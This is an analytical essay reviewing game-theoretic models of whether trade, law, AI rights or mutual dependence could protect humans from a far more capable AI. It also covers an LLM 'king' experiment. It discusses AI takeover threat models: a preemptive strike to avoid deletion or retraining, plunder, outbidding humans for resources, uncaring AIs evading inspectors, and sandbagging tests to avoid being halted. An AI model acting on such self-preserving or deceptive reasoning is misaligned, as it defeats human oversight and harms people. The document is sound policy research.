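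Borah based the game on a 2011 experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which 19 human kings took an average of $18.16. The comparison makes the models look better than they should, because the people played only once, while the models had eleven more rounds to play and so more reason to hold back. The connotations of the word "king" don't seem to explain the results, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly the same when Borah replaced the role names with neutral labels.

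The greediest kings also earned less than they would have as equals. With GPT-4o-mini as king, all four agents together earned about $42, while in a group of equals the same model earned about $258 per agent. It seemed able to identify the better strategy, since all six models in the table chose the more profitable long-term option at least 92 percent of the time in a separate test. These kings behaved like Olson's roving bandits although they had good reason to act like settled ones. In the games that lasted, kings run by GPT-4o and o3 took little until the final round and then took a large share, as Olson would expect of a ruler about to lose power.

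The experiment is therefore some evidence that learning from human writing isn't enough to make a model show restraint. Most of the models in the table sustained the pool when the agents were equals, but not when one agent could take everything. But the experiment can't show how a far more capable AI would treat people, because it included no people and the king was no cleverer than the peasants. The same model played both, and the king's power came entirely from the rules. A more capable AI would presumably avoid ruining itself in the first round.

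The peasants also couldn't talk to one another, punish the king, form an alliance or leave, all ways that weaker peoples have sometimes protected themselves. The king didn't need them, because the pool grew back without their work. A patient king would have gained most by getting rid of the peasants, but the rules didn't allow it.

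## Whether trade, law or mutual need could protect humanity

The peasants in Borah's game had no work to withhold and no court to appeal to. Humanity starts in a stronger position, because people write the laws and supply the chips and electricity that AI systems run on. Three recent models differ on how long these advantages would protect us from a far more capable AI that did not share our aims. All three treat an AI as having goals, meaning only that it reliably behaves as if it did.

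### Why the two sides might fight

There is nearly always some deal that both sides would prefer to war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein asks what could stop people and AI from making one. He considers AI of roughly human power. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy 20 percent of the disputed resources, each can expect to get 40 percent of the total, on average, by fighting.

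The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance, each expects 56 percent from fighting, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely. Nobody has fought a war against an AI, scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of victory, and biological weapons may do nothing to software. Many people may also assume that an AI will always obey, and so see no reason to bargain with it.

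The commitment problem may be unusually severe too, because an AI's abilities can increase suddenly and because some of the most important deals would themselves shift power, for example by weakening an AI that accepts an off switch or strengthening one that is allowed to improve itself. A war might also be hard to limit. Human enemies often observe limits that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or a rule against attacking civilians, but an AI may have no territory or civilians.

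### Giving AI systems rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that present law makes conflict between humans and AI more likely. The law treats an AI as its maker's property. A company that finds its AI has the wrong goals has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the company. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Threatening to punish it would not deter it further, because it already expects the worst that people can do to it.

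These are the payoffs in their model:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | 5,000 for the AI, 0 for people |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | 0 for the AI, 5,000 for people | 3,000 each |

The AI gets more by attacking whether people attack (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000). People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

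A right not to be deleted might not be enough to change the outcome. People could still make the AI work for them, so it would keep the peace only if obeying got it more than the 1,000 it gets from fighting. People would keep the agreement only if it left them with more than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AI alone. Both conditions can be met if the two sides have 5,000 to divide, but not if they have 3,999. Every improvement in the AI's treatment also leaves people with less, so the AI would expect them to break the agreement. A contract not to fight wouldn't help either, because after a breach there might be no court left to hear the case.

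Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and an ordinary court could enforce the deal. Without property rights, someone could confiscate the AI's earnings. Without the right to sue, it would have no protection against people who threatened to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, and trade continues until somebody attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack.

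The calculation ignores impatience. According to a footnote, including it would generally mean only that more trades are needed, but more trades aren't always enough. If each trade is worth 0.999 times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. The factor has to be above 0.9994 for trading to be worth more than attacking. Two parties who trade every day can meet that condition if they value next year at about 80 percent of this year, but hardly anyone is patient enough if they trade once a year. The result therefore depends on how much a year's trade is worth compared with what an attacker would seize, and nobody knows either figure.

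Trade also doesn't remove the danger that each side attacks because it expects the other to. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to trade too. If it is worth 10,000, a chance of just over one in six is enough. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein want people to show that they intend to trade by granting the rights early. They would not let AI systems copy or improve themselves freely, or hide what they are doing. They point out that an AI with property has something to lose, so fines could help enforce these limits.

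Some evidence links trade to peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. But neither community could easily have got rid of the other. The English East India Company, by contrast, traded in Bengal for about a century and then conquered it.

The proposal is meant for moderately powerful AI, which could lose a war and still has something to gain from people. Salib and Goldstein concede that a much more powerful AI may "simply not need anything from humans" and may risk nothing by attacking. If the first candidates for rights are that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They also admit that a moderately powerful AI might use its rights to gather the resources it needs to become that powerful.

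### What would restrain an AI that only wants to take

Thompson, an economist, models a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

At first people can punish an AI for theft, for instance by cutting off its electricity. The threat works only if they would lose less by carrying it out than by tolerating the theft. If they would lose 30 units by punishing a theft, they will punish a theft of 100 units but not one of 20. An AI might therefore take a great deal through many small thefts, unless people had committed themselves to punishing small thefts even at a loss.

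If people cannot punish an AI, they may still be able to flee to a rival AI, or the AI may be patient enough to tax them rather than take everything, like the ruler Mancur Olson described. If neither protection exists, they can insist on being paid in advance, as African villagers did with armed caravans.

The worst outcome therefore requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't escape it, and that it cares little about the future. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, since software has no natural lifespan. Some researchers want to build AI with short-term goals so that it won't seek power, but if this argument is right, such an AI would be more likely to plunder.

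People may escape the worst outcome and still be badly off. Thompson extends the argument to slavery and concludes that a patient AI would give its slaves healthcare and education if that raised their output. This would still be extraction. The owner's interest is an unreliable protection, as it was for slaves in Jamaica.

The three conditions also omit an important assumption, that the AI wants something people produce. If machines can supply zinc more cheaply, a patient AI gains by replacing people, just as a patient ruler gains by bringing in settlers who pay more. Even people who produce only for themselves need land and energy, which the AI may want. Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, and suggests that they might pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could pay with if they had nothing it wanted.

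### How much an uncaring AI would leave

The third model, from *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), treats the AI's need for people as a variable. It compares a peaceful agreement with life before AI instead of with war. This matters because an agreement can be better than war and still leave people poorer than before, as the valley's tribute did.

People and the AI divide one unit of resources, and $x$ is the human share. Human welfare is

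$$1-e^{-sx},$$

where $e$ is about 2.718 and $s$ is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and $s$ was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, $s$ is 5, and people reach 0.63 again with only a fifth of the resources, because 5 times a fifth is 1.

The AI's output is its capability multiplied by its share, as long as people get enough to keep working and running the infrastructure. If they don't, its output falls to a fraction $\theta$ of that amount. This fraction ranges from 0, where the AI can do nothing without people, to 1, where it loses no output when they stop working.

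If an AI that doesn't care about people leaves them 20 percent of the resources and they keep working, it produces 80 percent of what it could produce with all the resources and their help. If it takes everything and does without them, it produces a fraction $\theta$ of that maximum, so it gains from the exchange only while $\theta$ is below 80 percent. Making the AI more capable doesn't change this limit, because capability multiplies both outputs equally. If people needed 30 percent of the resources to keep working, the limit would be 70 percent.

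| Productivity of resources in human hands, compared with before AI | Share people need to be as well off as before | Exchange can provide it only if, without people, the AI could achieve less than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 50% of its output |
| 5 times | 20% | 80% |
| 20 times | 5% | 95% |
| 100 times | 1% | 99% |

Better technology reduces the resources needed to support people, so a good deal with the AI may remain possible until it hardly needs them. No such deal is possible once the AI doesn't need them at all.

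People may also fail to get a deal that could benefit both sides. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them only what keeps them working, unless refusing would leave them better off than that. If 5 percent of the resources is enough and $s$ is 5, their welfare is about 0.22, roughly a third of what it was before AI, even if the AI depends on them completely. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. An exchange that would benefit both sides existed in 62 percent of them, but an uncaring AI's bargain with people benefited both in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not forecasts.

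People can also get a share of the resources by making threats. When the AI doesn't need them, they can keep a fifth of the resources only if they could destroy more than a fifth of its output. The ability to destroy 30 units is a serious threat to an AI that produces 100, but much less so to one that produces 1,000. An AI that gives up resources to avoid such damage would have been better off without people, so the relation is no longer a partnership.

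### How much it would have to care

Once people have neither work the AI needs nor a serious threat, they will be as well off as before only if it cares about them. Mohseni gives human welfare a weight of $\alpha$ in the AI's decisions and its own goal a weight of $1-\alpha$. Write $\kappa$ for its capability, $x_h$ for the share people need and $b_H$ for their welfare before AI. Leaving people that share costs the AI $\kappa x_h$ of its own goal and gives people $b_H$, so the AI will do it only if

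$$\alpha \ge \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b_H}.$$

With a share of a fifth and welfare of 0.63, the minimum weight is 0.24 at a capability of 1, 0.76 at 10, 0.97 at 100 and 0.997 at 1,000. It rises because the AI could do more with that fifth as its capability grows, while what people get from it stays the same.

This assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that resources become ever more valuable to it as it grows more capable. The required weight would stop rising if the AI had a goal it could finish, or if resources became more productive in human hands as fast as the AI became more capable.

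The numbers depend on the units. If we count human welfare in thousandths, the old level is 632 instead of 0.63, and the minimum weight at a capability of 1,000 falls from 0.997 to 0.24. So 0.997 doesn't mean that an AI has to be 99.7 percent kind. Mohseni claims only that if the goals are insatiable, the minimum weight approaches 1 as capability grows, in any fixed units.

According to Mohseni's summary, Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) argues that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. The history of the Congo supports this, since the rubber companies terrorised villagers to get their labour.

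Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get all it wanted without using what they have. But an AI with insatiable goals would want their land, energy and materials, and it could get these without violence by outbidding them. People may also want to be able to correct the AI, and even an AI with limited goals would accept correction only if it cared about them somewhat. Barnett's argument is therefore a good one for an AI whose goals can be fully satisfied, which is a reason to try to build AI with limited goals.

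### What human work would be worth

Salib and Goldstein expect trade to last long after AI surpasses people at every task, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because that half hour is worth $500 to her. An AI with more valuable things to do might likewise hire people for work it could do better itself.

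Whether trade would protect humans depends on what the AI is short of. Suppose a repair takes a robot two hours of chip time and 5 units of energy, while a human technician uses no chips but needs 20 units of energy, including food and heating. An AI that is short of chips will hire the technician. An AI that is short of energy will do the repair itself, and would have a reason to take the technician's 20 units as well. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark".

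They hope that a capable AI would end the energy shortage, perhaps with fusion power, and then be short of chips instead. But the economics writer Noah Smith, whose work they draw on, makes an exception that could undo this hope. As Mohseni reports it, an AI could gain from starving people if it can turn energy into more computing.

Mohseni also objects more generally that comparative advantage shows only that people can add something to the AI's output, not that they can add enough to meet their needs. If a chip can do an hour's human work for ten cents, no AI will pay a person more than ten cents for it. Salib and Goldstein's model can't show whether people would earn enough, because it fixes the gain from each trade at 3 however capable the AI becomes. People could also sell land or minerals, but as Salib and Goldstein note, that would protect them only until they had none left to sell.

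### Rival AIs

Competition among AI systems also helps people less as the systems need them less. Rival AIs would offer people more for their cooperation, but none would offer more than that cooperation was worth to it. If each could do 90 percent of its work without people, bidding could give people at most 10 percent of the resources, half the 20 percent they need in Mohseni's example. Copies of one model might bargain together instead of bidding against each other.

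People would also be competing with each other. If several groups can supply the same thing, an AI can use that competition to bargain each one down until none is better off than it would be without a deal. Only people who control something irreplaceable, such as the factories that make the most advanced chips, would keep much bargaining power.

Rivalry could also favour AI systems that take more. Mohseni considers a population in which systems that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose that caring systems leave people 20 percent of their resources and uncaring ones leave nothing, but inspectors catch half of the uncaring ones and confiscate 60 percent of what they have. Uncaring systems then lose 30 percent on average, more than the 20 percent that caring systems give up, so the uncaring systems die out. If inspectors confiscated only 30 percent, the average loss would be 15 percent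 and uncaring systems would spread. The inspectors might themselves be AI systems from the same population. They would then catch fewer offenders as uncaring systems spread, and even if they confiscated 60 percent, uncaring systems would take over once they exceeded a third of the population.

Companies and customers decide which AI systems to keep using, and Mohseni counts dropping a bad system as a penalty. Thompson's market for theft could therefore work as long as AIs want what people make and people can tell which AI takes less from them. Once that is no longer true, a second powerful AI may only be another competitor for land and energy.

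### Whether law can outlast leverage

According to Mohseni, the economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that people could live on income from what they own, as retired people do. One attraction of this approach is that nobody would have to give an AI the right values first, since people already live peacefully among strangers whose values they don't know.

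AI systems might also need property law to deal with one another. If so, taking human property could put their own at risk, much as an attack on Iceland's fishing limit would have put Britain's at risk. In Mohseni's terms, conflict would then be costly for the AI even if people themselves could not retaliate.

Salib and Goldstein think law matters partly because it helps each side predict what the other will do. But they accept that it can't create gains from trade where none exist, so private rights would do little good once people had nothing to offer. Mohseni adds that somebody has to enforce the law after people have lost their leverage. If another AI enforces it, people's protection depends on how much that AI cares about them. A constraint inside the AI could serve instead, but it would be a form of alignment.

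Hanson's proposal partly survives this objection, since AIs that needed property law themselves would have a reason to enforce it. But they could protect one another's property and not ours. American courts kept upholding settlers' titles after the army had marched the Cherokee off their land. Human property would probably be safest if AIs found it hard to separate from their own, for example if both held shares in the same companies.

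### Promises made while people are stronger

For now people are the stronger side, so an AI has reason to doubt their promises. Salib and Goldstein say that if AI systems with rights did something terrifying, those rights would probably not stop people from acting against the systems. That should reassure anyone worried about granting rights too early, but it also gives an AI less reason to trust the rights it is granted.

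While people can still enforce rules, they can forbid an AI to improve itself without supervision and require it to record how it uses computing power. They can also prepare ways to deter an attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people. An off switch that worked only some of the time would also discourage an attack. Both would stop deterring the AI if it learned to get round them or no longer needed the chips.

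An early agreement about later terms could also keep people from stopping AI development when continuing could benefit both sides. In Mohseni's two-period model, people can stop development after the first period and keep the deal they have. They will stop if they expect a worse deal later, which is wasteful when some other division would make both sides better off. In one worked example, people stopped wastefully in 65 percent of the situations considered when the AI gave their welfare no weight. The figure rose to 86 percent when the weight was 0.8, because people already had a better deal to lose, and fell to zero at 0.998. A credible promise of a large enough share would have prevented the wasteful stops. But the promise would have to bind an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced it, and if people wait to ask for it, the terms will reflect the AI's greater strength.

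People also need to know when to stop. Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities and a cap on their growth. The cap can undermine the measurement, because an AI that would be halted for scoring above a certain level has a reason to do badly on the tests. Mohseni shows that even an AI that cares about people can have this reason, if it values being allowed to continue. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to stop on capability alone, and recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still depends on people.

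Even commitments that hold may protect only some people. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about them, these people stay better off than before AI until it can do 92 percent of its work alone. When it can do half its work alone, the other 95 percent already need it to care about them if they are to stay better off. The gap arises because the example assumes that the larger group bargains less well and would lose more in a conflict, as was often true of villagers whose chiefs made the deals.

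No early agreement can guarantee its terms once the AI can ignore every enforcer. Before then, people could learn how to make an AI care about them and how to check that it does. An AI that really cared about people would still protect them when they could no longer enforce a promise, but if they had failed to make it care, they might not be able to correct the mistake.
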